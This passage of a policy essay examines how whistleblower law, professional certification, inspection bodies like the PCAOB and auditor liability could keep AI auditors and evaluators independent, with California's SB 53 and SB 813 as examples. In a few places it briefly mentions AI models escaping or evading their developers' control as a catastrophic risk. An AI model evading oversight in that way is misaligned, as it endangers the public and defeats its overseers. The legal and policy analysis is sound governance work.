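When objections inside the company fail, overseers may want to warn somebody outside it, but confidentiality terms often restrict what they can say. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were legal.

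California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fixes this. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general labor law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. Violations include misleading the public about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, failing to follow their published safety framework. Before the law passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might not be illegal.

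A narrower group can report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The danger must also stem from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve mass-casualty weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading control. A covered employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law does not expressly protect anyone who tells a journalist.

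The law helps covered employees who sue over retaliation. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, they need only show that the report probably contributed to their punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

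Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, send monthly updates to those who use it, and report to officers and directors each quarter. This improves on some voluntary policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a low score for its speak-up culture because it referred to a policy on raising concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Even with an anonymous channel, a company may be able to work out who raised a concern if only five people knew about a test result. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify the person.

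The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of these rules and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. The Act's list of fines does not cover retaliation, but Illinois already had a broader whistleblower law. It protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. An Illinois tester who feared that a medical chatbot might kill ten people could rely on the older law but not on the catastrophic-risk rule. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, but the state's general whistleblower law protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that break no law.

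EU law protects more kinds of people. Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU's whistleblowing directive lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers alongside employees. Since August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities, and can go public if they reasonably believe there is imminent danger or if the authorities miss the deadline to respond, usually three months. Countries have applied the rules on going public differently. A researcher in San Francisco with an American contract would normally get none of this protection.

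| | California | Illinois, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a breach of the law | Any employee | Any employee | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks, reported by covered employees | Any substantial and specific danger to the public | Generally not covered |
| Telling the press | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected | Protected in limited cases |

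The largest gap in legal protection is for contract red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that red-teamers may be unable to speak publicly without breaking non-disclosure agreements, and that companies are moving the work to outside vendors, often overseas. SB 53 bans contracts that silence covered employees, but LawAI concludes that it leaves out contractors unless a court decides that a long-term contractor is really an employee. A federal trade-secrets law protects contractors from liability if they give confidential information to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't require anyone to hire them again.

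Congress could close this gap. Sayidali and colleagues favor a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect AI workers who report substantial and specific dangers, even dangers that break no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

### What a refusal would cost

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who disclose something, and an overseer who refuses an instruction may not have disclosed anything. But California's general labor law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. If a large developer's published framework promises a test before release, an evaluator could lawfully refuse to help release the model without that test. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for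 the change within 30 days.

American courts have been cautious about using professional ethics to protect employees who object to their work. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor objected to developing a children's medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin, lost her place on the project and resigned. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee who refused to violate it, but she lost because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. An AI overseer would have a harder case because AI oversight has no code with comparable standing.

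A duty to the public would change little for a governance officer who cannot withhold approval, because a committee of executives can approve a launch that the officer refuses to endorse. Officers who are also lawyers owe their professional duties mostly to the company, as their client. The Illinois General Assembly has at least required outside auditors to assess, from 2028, whether large frontier developers have designated and empowered senior staff to carry out their safety rules.

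An internal auditor has a stronger position because the profession's standards support refusing to sign a misleading report, and the auditor can take the dispute to the board. The auditor's professional duty could override a manager's instruction, but probably not the board's.

Staff evaluators and red-teamers have the best case for refusing when a manager tells them to falsify a result. California and Illinois both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator asked to help write one could point to a legal duty as well as a professional one. Evaluators have much less protection if the company records the result accurately and releases the model anyway. Like engineers under the industrial exemption, they work for an employer that doesn't need their signature to go ahead.

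Anyone who refuses today risks their salary and any shares they have not yet earned. A foreign researcher on the usual skilled-worker visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the United States. Even a strong retaliation claim can turn into an argument about motive. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A contract red-teamer might not even have a dismissal to dispute, because the vendor can stop offering work.

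## Whether certificates and professional bodies would give independence

Today, an overseer who refuses an instruction mostly does so alone. Emma Logan, deputy president of the British computing society BCS, wants a profession that expects its members to object. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, she told a conference in Edinburgh that professionals sometimes have to challenge things, even when it is awkward. She also said that four in five BCS members wanted recognized ethics training or certification.

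The argument that credentials give independence fits self-employed dentists quite well, but AI overseers much less well. According to this argument, a certificate shows that its holder can do the work, and people who can do the work have other clients or job offers, so they can afford to refuse improper pressure. A professional body gives them a reason to refuse, because it can strike off anyone who gives in.

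### From passing an exam to refusing a client

The AI certificates now on sale mostly test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so they show that the holder has studied the subject. Employers can't easily tell which certificates show more than that. "Some [certifications] just look nice," a person with a stake in certification told Groves and colleagues. Experienced practitioners have little reason to take an exam in what they already do, so a certificate might mark its holder as a newcomer. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms rely on in-house training for auditors, because relevant outside courses are expensive and few have much practical use.

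An ethics exam is even weaker evidence. In 2022 the accounting firm EY paid a $100 million penalty to the SEC, the US securities regulator, after 49 of its auditors shared answers to ethics exams required for their accounting licenses. Hundreds more had cheated on other compulsory courses.

The claim that competent auditors can find other clients is better supported. DSIT reports that assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to attract and keep skilled staff, so a good bias auditor can probably find more work. But certificates also make auditors look interchangeable, so a company that dislikes one auditor's conclusions can more easily hire another with the same qualification. Evaluators of frontier models have only a handful of developers as possible clients, and a certificate doesn't increase that number.

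Other clients don't guarantee a refusal either. Arthur Andersen had more than 2,000 other listed companies on its books when it approved Enron's accounts.

A professional body can threaten to withdraw a certificate, but the threat is weak when no law requires one. An auditor who lost ISACA's AI certificate might be embarrassed, and some employers might care, whereas an American accountant who loses a license can no longer sign audits.

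The bodies that issue certificates can also have a financial reason to be lenient with members. IAPP and ISACA earn money from memberships, courses, exams and conference sponsorship. Employers often pay their staff's fees, and some of those employers are companies whose AI systems the members check. A body that expelled the governance chief of a large technology firm could lose a sponsor and several hundred candidates. Nobody has shown that either association has been lenient for this reason, and both also have a reason to be strict, since a certificate is worth less if incompetent people hold it. But incompetence only lowers the certificate's value if outsiders find out about it, and a lenient AI audit can stay hidden for years.

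### What practitioners want from certification

*Going pro?* is still the most detailed evidence on what people in the field think of credentials. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification, and nearly all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help.

The interviewees agreed that an assurance team needs three kinds of expertise. The first is technical knowledge, particularly of statistics and data science. The second is enough understanding of law and policy to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification. The third is experience of corporate risk management, which includes knowing when helping a client prepare for an audit would compromise the audit. The interviewees doubted that any one person would have deep expertise in all three, and preferred teams of specialists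 to generalists. This is a problem for certifying individuals, because a certificate in one person's name can't show that the team has the right mix.

Interviewees did not agree on anything more specific. Some with a background in financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as convenient shorthand with clients. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The same practitioner said a certificate therefore has to be general enough to remain useful after the next change in technology and precise enough to mean something, but nobody had a design that did both.

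Interviewees disagreed most about who should do the certifying, and many suggested their own organization. They generally accepted that a government or a national accreditation scheme should back any certification, and one proposed the accreditation service UKAS for Britain. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body to judge quality, people who put other interests first could capture the field. They also conclude that any scheme will need a way to punish malpractice. Two interviewees thought regulators should punish it.

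The study's best-known finding is that certification is "not a silver bullet". Clients who can't judge an auditor may be no better at judging the auditor's certificate. A qualification can also go out of date when the technology or the law changes. The most dangerous case is an auditor who assumes a general certificate covers a specialized field, and approves a medical system without understanding medicine. The public may already trust certificates too much. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

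Most of this concerns quality. When interviewees did connect professionalization with independence, they did so through standards. Several said that clear external standards help auditors show that their findings are objective. An auditor in a dispute with a client can point to the standard, and has less room to drift toward the client's view without noticing. But current standards often give an auditor little to point to. One interviewee complained that a company could comply with parts of ISO/IEC 42001 by doing "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount, with room to "build a Walmart between the two".

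Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, with separate tracks for skills such as technical testing, risk management and law. They also want training and certification to show how assurance serves both the client's business priorities and public accountability. That makes sense as marketing, since few laws require anyone to buy assurance, but independence matters most when those two aims conflict. Their call for a strong ethical culture has better support, since King found in an experiment that pressure from a group with shared norms could remove auditors' bias.

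Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the participants also had their own audits, courses or standards to promote.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has gone further than any other in trying to create an AI assurance profession. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered three models. The government could back certificates or a register for individuals, certify firms' methods (such as a procedure for bias audits), or encourage the accreditation of whole firms.

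DSIT put individuals first, largely because it thought the market was too immature for the alternatives. Many of the technical standards for testing AI are new and not widely used, so certifying a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to update. Certification would also be expensive for small firms. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. DSIT also saw no practical way to write general requirements for accrediting assurance firms, because their services vary so much.

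The same immaturity makes it hard to certify individuals, because nobody can test a person's command of methods that the field has not settled. DSIT partly accepts this. It says that setting up a regulator and professional standard for assurance workers now may be premature, and it wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certification or registration would follow, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. As a model, DSIT cites the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses security specialists against a common professional standard.

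Whether accrediting firms or certifying individuals comes first matters for independence. When UKAS accredits a firm, it checks that the firm can work impartially as well as competently, whereas certifying an individual does not change the firm's contracts or fees. DSIT identified four barriers to a trusted market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It did not list the fact that clients choose and pay their auditors.

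In June 2026 DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, initially for one year, to carry out the plan. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the organizations involved. BCS leads the Consortium, with Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, as chair and Sharron Gunn, the society's chief executive, as vice-chair. The other core members are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes the five parts of the work.

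| Part of the work | What the Consortium should produce in its first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of the skills and competencies that assurance professionals need |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Access to information | A statement of what assurance providers need to see |
| Data standards | Recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to fit in with other countries |
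| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on the route to formal recognition |

The technology trade association techUK leads an Industry Advisory Group. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK promises that companies building, buying and deploying AI will have their voice "embedded throughout the process". It also says that the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute are responsible for measurement. This work could protect independence as much as a code of ethics, because an agreed way to measure a system leaves an auditor less room to favor the client.

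Several participants have a commercial interest in the outcome. BCS grants professional registrations, BSI sells certification of AI management systems, and UKAS charges for accreditation. The companies that techUK represents include future clients of the auditors. These companies can give valuable advice on what information an auditor can safely see, because they hold it, but they also have an interest in mild rules on independence. BCS says the code is meant to cover independence, and its wording on fees and repeat business will help show how much influence these companies had.

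By late 2026 the plan was still mostly unfinished. In September techUK described the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs as under way. On November 30 Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that the Consortium was "driving work on the profession", but named no finished product.

A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, though governments could give it more force through their purchasing. BCS's *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* recommends making registration a condition of every public-sector technology role, including those of contractors in the supply chain. An auditor who lost registration would then lose access to government work. That would hurt a firm that audits systems for hospitals and councils, but it would have little effect on one that works only for private AI developers.

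### How accountancy regulated itself

For decades, American accountants had everything that is supposed to make credentialed professionals independent. The people who audited Enron held state licenses, and a state board could end their careers. Their firm, Arthur Andersen, had many other clients. It also had an internal group that ruled on difficult accounting questions. One member of that group, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

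The accounting profession's main safeguard was peer review, in which firms inspected each other's work every three years. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report in December 2001, the month Enron filed for bankruptcy. No major firm had failed a review in the roughly 25 years that peer review had existed. Reviewers had a reason to be lenient, because the firm they reviewed might later review them or one of their allies.

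A Public Oversight Board, most of whose members came from outside the profession, supervised the system. The accountants' institute funded it. In January 2000 an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 violations of the rules against auditors owning shares in clients, and the SEC asked the board to arrange special reviews at other large firms. That May, the section of the institute that funded the board refused to pay for them. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002.

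Peer review had some value. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones, so clients treated the results as informative. But most of the firms in their study were small, and the failure of a small firm would have concerned few people. The system was weakest for the five giant firms, because a bad report on any of them would have alarmed investors across the country.

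In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced self-regulation for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every firm that audits a listed company must register with the board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors can read the auditors' working papers, and it can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified accountants. Its money comes mainly from a levy that listed companies must pay regardless of what they think of the inspections.

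In 2023, the inspectors still found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they examined, meaning that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% among the four largest American firms. These rates overstate how common serious deficiencies are across all audits, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. A deficient audit can also still reach the correct opinion.

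A better test of inspection compares auditors who face it with similar auditors who don't. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could make this comparison because some countries, including China, did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in America. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a company might not survive and to report weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate earnings less. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

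Countries that block inspections may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, so Lamoreaux's result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Still, the two studies have similar results, and neither result depends on a change in auditors' qualifications; American auditors, for instance, held the same licenses before and after inspections began.

Inspection can be corrupted too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a former inspector whom KPMG had hired, and some from an inspector who hoped for a job there. KPMG reviewed the listed audits again before the inspectors came. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

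The PCAOB also depends on politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and handed its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the clause didn't belong in a budget bill. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC later approved a 2026 budget for the board that was about 9% smaller. Funding the PCAOB through a levy protects it from the companies that pay the levy, but the SEC still appoints its members and approves its spending.

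### What a body for AI overseers would need

A professional body with the PCAOB's powers would change an auditor's incentive to conceal a fault. In the earlier example, honesty cost the auditor $2 million on average and concealment only $1 million, because the chance of discovery was just 5%. If inspections raised that chance to 15%, concealment would cost $3 million on average, more than honesty.

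An inspector could raise the chance of discovery that far without examining an excessive share of audits. About one in ten would be enough if the inspector always recognized a concealed fault, and about one in five if the inspector recognized half of them.

For frontier evaluators, the result depends on how many clients they have. Suppose again that each client is worth $4 million in future profit. An evaluator with five clients risks losing $16 million from the other four if its concealment is discovered. At a 15% chance of discovery, concealment has an expected cost of $2.4 million, so honesty is still more profitable. With two clients, the expected cost falls to $0.6 million. Even if the professional body expelled the evaluator, which would lose it both clients, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 25% for honesty to be more profitable. But there are so few frontier audits that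 the body could inspect every one, which no accounting regulator could do.

The calculations also depend on the other clients hearing about the concealment and leaving. The PCAOB's public reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, and its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that audit firms did not lose or gain clients in response to the board's reports, though they had under peer review. A body for AI overseers would therefore have to publish more than the PCAOB does, or impose fines large enough to deter concealment even if no clients leave.

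Membership would have to be compulsory, at least for audits that a law requires, or an expelled auditor could keep auditing. The body would need the power to read auditors' records and the confidential material behind them, including anything a developer had redacted from the public version. It would also need money that neither its members nor their clients could withhold, though developers could still supply it if a law set the amount. People from outside the field should hold most of the seats, although the Public Oversight Board shows that outsiders achieve little if the profession can cut off their funds.

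| | Needed to do the work | Inspects members' work | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants' peer review | In practice, for large firms | Yes, through rival firms | The profession |
| PCAOB | Yes, for audits of listed companies | Yes | Levy on listed companies |
| IAPP and ISACA certificates | No | No | Fees and sponsorship |
| California's registry | Yes, for covered audits | Only if someone reports a violation | The state or registration fees |
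| Britain's planned register | No | Not decided | Not decided |

An inspector also needs standards to inspect against. The PCAOB can call an audit deficient without proving that the accounts are wrong, because its standards require auditors to collect a certain amount of evidence. A body inspecting AI evaluators could likewise start by checking whether an evaluator ran enough trials to support its conclusion, recorded the limits on its access, and disclosed who could edit the report. Ruling that an evaluator had underestimated a catastrophic risk would be much harder, because experts disagree about how to measure such risks.

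Another gap is that the PCAOB inspects outside audit firms but does not oversee the accountants on a company's own staff. An AI oversight body with the same scope would leave out governance officers and in-house red-teamers, who make up much of the field. Covering them would mean inspecting the developers themselves, which is closer to direct regulation of AI companies than to the work of a professional body.

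### Higher prices and fewer auditors

Economists have measured the drawbacks of restricting entry to other occupations. A 2015 White House report reviewed studies of licensing in American occupations and found that stricter rules usually raised prices, by 3% to 16%. Only two of the 12 studies that looked at quality found that it improved. In accountancy, most American states came to require 150 hours of university credit for a license, about a year more than an ordinary degree. John Barrios (2022) found that this rule cut the number of people entering the profession by about 15%, without any sign that those who still entered were better. In 2025 several states began to offer an alternative to the requirement.

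The evidence on inspection is more favorable. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. The firms that left had done worse work on average, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to issue warnings. Driving out weak auditors is better than driving out people who can't afford another year of university. Some competent small firms surely left as well, because compliance costs fall hardest on firms with few clients.

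AI assurance is already short of people, so it has less room for error. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the EU's rules for platform audits were so demanding that they had more or less handed the market to the Big Four accounting firms. Concentration also weakens discipline. Andersen's collapse left four giant firms, and regulators became nervous about losing another. When KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. If only three evaluators in the world can test a frontier model properly, a professional body will hesitate to expel one of them, and all three will have less reason to fear expulsion.

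The strictest version of closure would cover many more people than auditors. BCS wants the government to require AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with chartered status. According to the Engineering Council, which oversees professional titles in British engineering, 82% of respondents to a BCS survey wanted registration for IT professionals in high-impact AI roles. Half thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards. techUK is less keen on a single required route into the profession, and Buckley asks the government to support flexible certification pathways instead.

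Reserving all testing of AI systems for registered professionals could also exclude the people with the least reason to please a developer. None of the researchers and reporters behind *Gender Shades* or ProPublica's COMPAS investigation had an auditing qualification. A law with that restriction would have made their work illegal, or at least easy for the companies they criticized to dismiss. University researchers and small charities could seldom afford the fees, insurance and continuing education.

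Lawmakers can avoid most of this harm by restricting only who can sign audits that the law requires. Anyone could still test a model and publish the results, much as anyone can criticize a company's accounts without being its auditor. California's registry roughly follows this approach, since it covers only compliance audits. A professor who sends matched résumés to a hiring tool probably doesn't need to register. A legal clinic might have to if a company invites it to review its compliance controls for free, because the law covers anyone who conducts such an audit, paid or not.

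## Whether liability would give independence

Courts could also discourage auditors from hiding faults by ordering them to compensate people who relied on a false or careless report. People debating AI audits often confuse this liability with the developer's own, which some lawmakers have wanted to reduce for companies that pass an audit. The threat of damages gives an auditor a reason to report faults, but shielding developers from lawsuits when they pass an audit gives them a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

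In the earlier example, where nobody could sue, honesty cost the auditor $2 million on average and concealment cost $1 million. If discovery also brought $30 million in damages, the auditor would lose $50 million in total if caught. With a 5% chance of discovery, concealment would then cost $2.5 million on average, more than honesty. This assumes that somebody could sue the auditor, win and collect.

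### Whom a financial auditor must compensate

In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven audited Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet. It showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had entered $706,843 of invented sales in the ledger, and the auditors had included them without checking the invoices. Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet before it lent Stern money. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 against the auditors.

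In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court accepted that a jury could find the audit negligent, but held that the auditors owed their duty of care to the client, not to every lender who might see the balance sheet. Chief Judge Cardozo reasoned that otherwise a single slip could create liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

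Outsiders could still sue for fraud, which covers an auditor who claims knowledge it doesn't have, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim. Cardozo also kept an exception from an earlier case, in which a bean seller had asked public weighers to send the buyer a copy of their certificate. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for their mistake because the purpose of their job was to inform that buyer. A manufacturer could be liable even to people it had never dealt with if its carelessness created a risk of serious physical injury.

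Britain's highest court took a similar line in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo took over an electronics company, Fidelity, after reading accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million, when Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The judges ruled that the auditors owed a duty to the company and to its shareholders as a body, but not to an investor deciding whether to buy shares. Huntley and Mirchandani (1996), in *Liability of auditors*, cite a 1995 case to show that this protection has limits. A partner at BDO Binder Hamlyn had told a prospective buyer at a meeting that he stood by the accounts, and the firm lost the case.

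Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 goes further by letting people who buy shares in a public offering sue the accountants who certified false figures in the registration statement. To escape liability, the accountants must prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the figures. Buyers usually don't have to show that they read them. The law largely avoids the indeterminate liability that Cardozo worried about, because it defines who can sue, caps damages by the offering price and sets a three-year deadline. It doesn't cover ordinary annual accounts, for which investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness under federal law.

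Tuch (2025), in *Climate Disclosure and the Transformation of Gatekeeping*, argues that fear of liability shaped how banks and their advisers check a share offering. They built a standardized system in which many experts each verify a part. AI assurance also needs several kinds of specialist, but nothing comparable yet holds each of them accountable for their part.

### Whether liability improved audits

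Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg (2008) compared audits for companies' first share offerings, which section 11 covers, with later audits of the same companies. Under section 11, the stricter law, the accounts were more cautious and the auditors charged more. But section 11 also makes the company liable, so its managers may have been more careful too.

Differences between American states provide a second test. Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans (2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might fail if state law let more outsiders sue them. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan (2001) found that after Congress made it harder in 1995 to sue auditors, companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have received such a warning beforehand.

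Clive Lennox and Bing Li (2012), however, found no evidence that audits got worse when British firms changed their legal form to protect partners' personal assets. The firms themselves remained liable, so this finding doesn't show that liability is useless. Together, the studies suggest that auditors respond to the risk of lawsuits. Extra warnings are weaker evidence of better judgment, since an auditor may issue one mainly to protect itself.

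### Who could sue an AI auditor today

The client has the simplest claim, for breach of contract, but it will seldom complain that a report was too favorable. It might after an accident, when its own customers are suing it, but the contract may limit the auditor's liability to the fee. If the fee was $500,000, the threat of damages would add only $25,000 to the average cost of concealment in the example. The SEC does not consider a listed company's auditor independent if the company has agreed to protect the auditor from liability for its own negligence. SB 813, the Californian law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), has no equivalent rule.

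A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool after reading an audit report could sue the auditor for negligent misrepresentation. In California, under *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), it would have to show that the auditor meant to influence that purchase or a limited group of similar purchases. Auditors can make that hard to prove by stating in the report that only the client may rely on it.

People with physical injuries may have a better chance. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI auditor that let a developer advertise the auditor's approval could face a similar claim. Someone who had never heard of the audit would normally have to show that the auditor's carelessness increased the danger, or that the developer had relied on the audit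 instead of taking its own precautions.

Europe has a closer precedent for the notified bodies that will assess some high-risk AI. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law decides whether such a certifier must compensate patients. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, although TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. A certifier can therefore be liable to people other than the client who pays it, but the women with the implants waited about a decade after the scandal broke for that ruling.

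Applicants rejected by a biased résumé screener are much less likely to recover money from its auditor. They suffered no physical injury, they probably never saw the audit, and employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers.

Investors might be able to sue an evaluator under Section 11, which covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him," if that person consents to being named. An evaluator who let a developer cite its safety report in a share prospectus could fall within those words. A court would then have to decide whether AI evaluation was a profession, and the evaluator might prefer a ruling that it was not, to avoid liability.

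Regulators can act where private legal claims fail. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The case is a warning to auditors who claim to have done work they never did, but it does little to deter those who do the work and judge the client too leniently.

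In a letter about AB 1405, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. SB 813 creates no new legal claim against auditors. According to the text on GovBuddy, it also doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

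### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

There is a serious argument for reducing a developer's liability in return for an audit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, compared AI developers with telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He worried that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first rules for AI, and that unpredictable verdicts could repeat the insurance problems of the 1980s, when doctors, day-care providers and vaccine makers struggled to get coverage. He also cited estimates that only about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims.

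Ball proposed shielding developers who pass a private certifier's audits from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Developers would remain liable for their own accidents, such as a model escaping during a test, and would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The first version of SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, was much broader. Certification gave a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The state could revoke the certifier's status, but this would not compensate the family.

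| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit does for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Creates a presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | No protection in the official summary |
| September 2026, as enacted | Counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

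The May 2025 version followed objections from both business groups and lawyers for injured consumers. By January 2026 the technology association TechNet was complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives" for companies to take part. That July, the Assembly committee added the clause that became law. The consumers' lawyers had said courts could already consider an audit along with other evidence of how careful the company had been, and the clause is close to that position.

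This evidence could modestly favor independent auditors. If a developer cites an audit, the other side can ask who chose the auditor, what it could examine and how much it earned. A jury may give little weight to an easy audit, so a developer expecting lawsuits has some reason to choose a credible one. But the developer could also have its lawyers commission a private review first, and arrange the official audit only once it expected to pass.

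### Whether a shield would attract lenient certifiers

According to the Senate committee, certifiers that compete for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. A legal shield strengthens that reason because it makes the certificate more valuable. Suppose the shield raises an honest auditor's chance of losing the client from 50% to 90%. In the earlier example, honesty would then cost the auditor $3.6 million on average. Damages of $30 million would no longer deter concealment, and they would have to exceed $52 million to do so.

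Companies that buy carbon credits have raised a similar issue. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Climate Claims Be Immune from Greenwashing Allegations?* describes lawsuits over whether an outside program's approval of the credits should protect a company's climate claims regardless of their quality. Some of these programs are known for approving credits with no real climate benefit.

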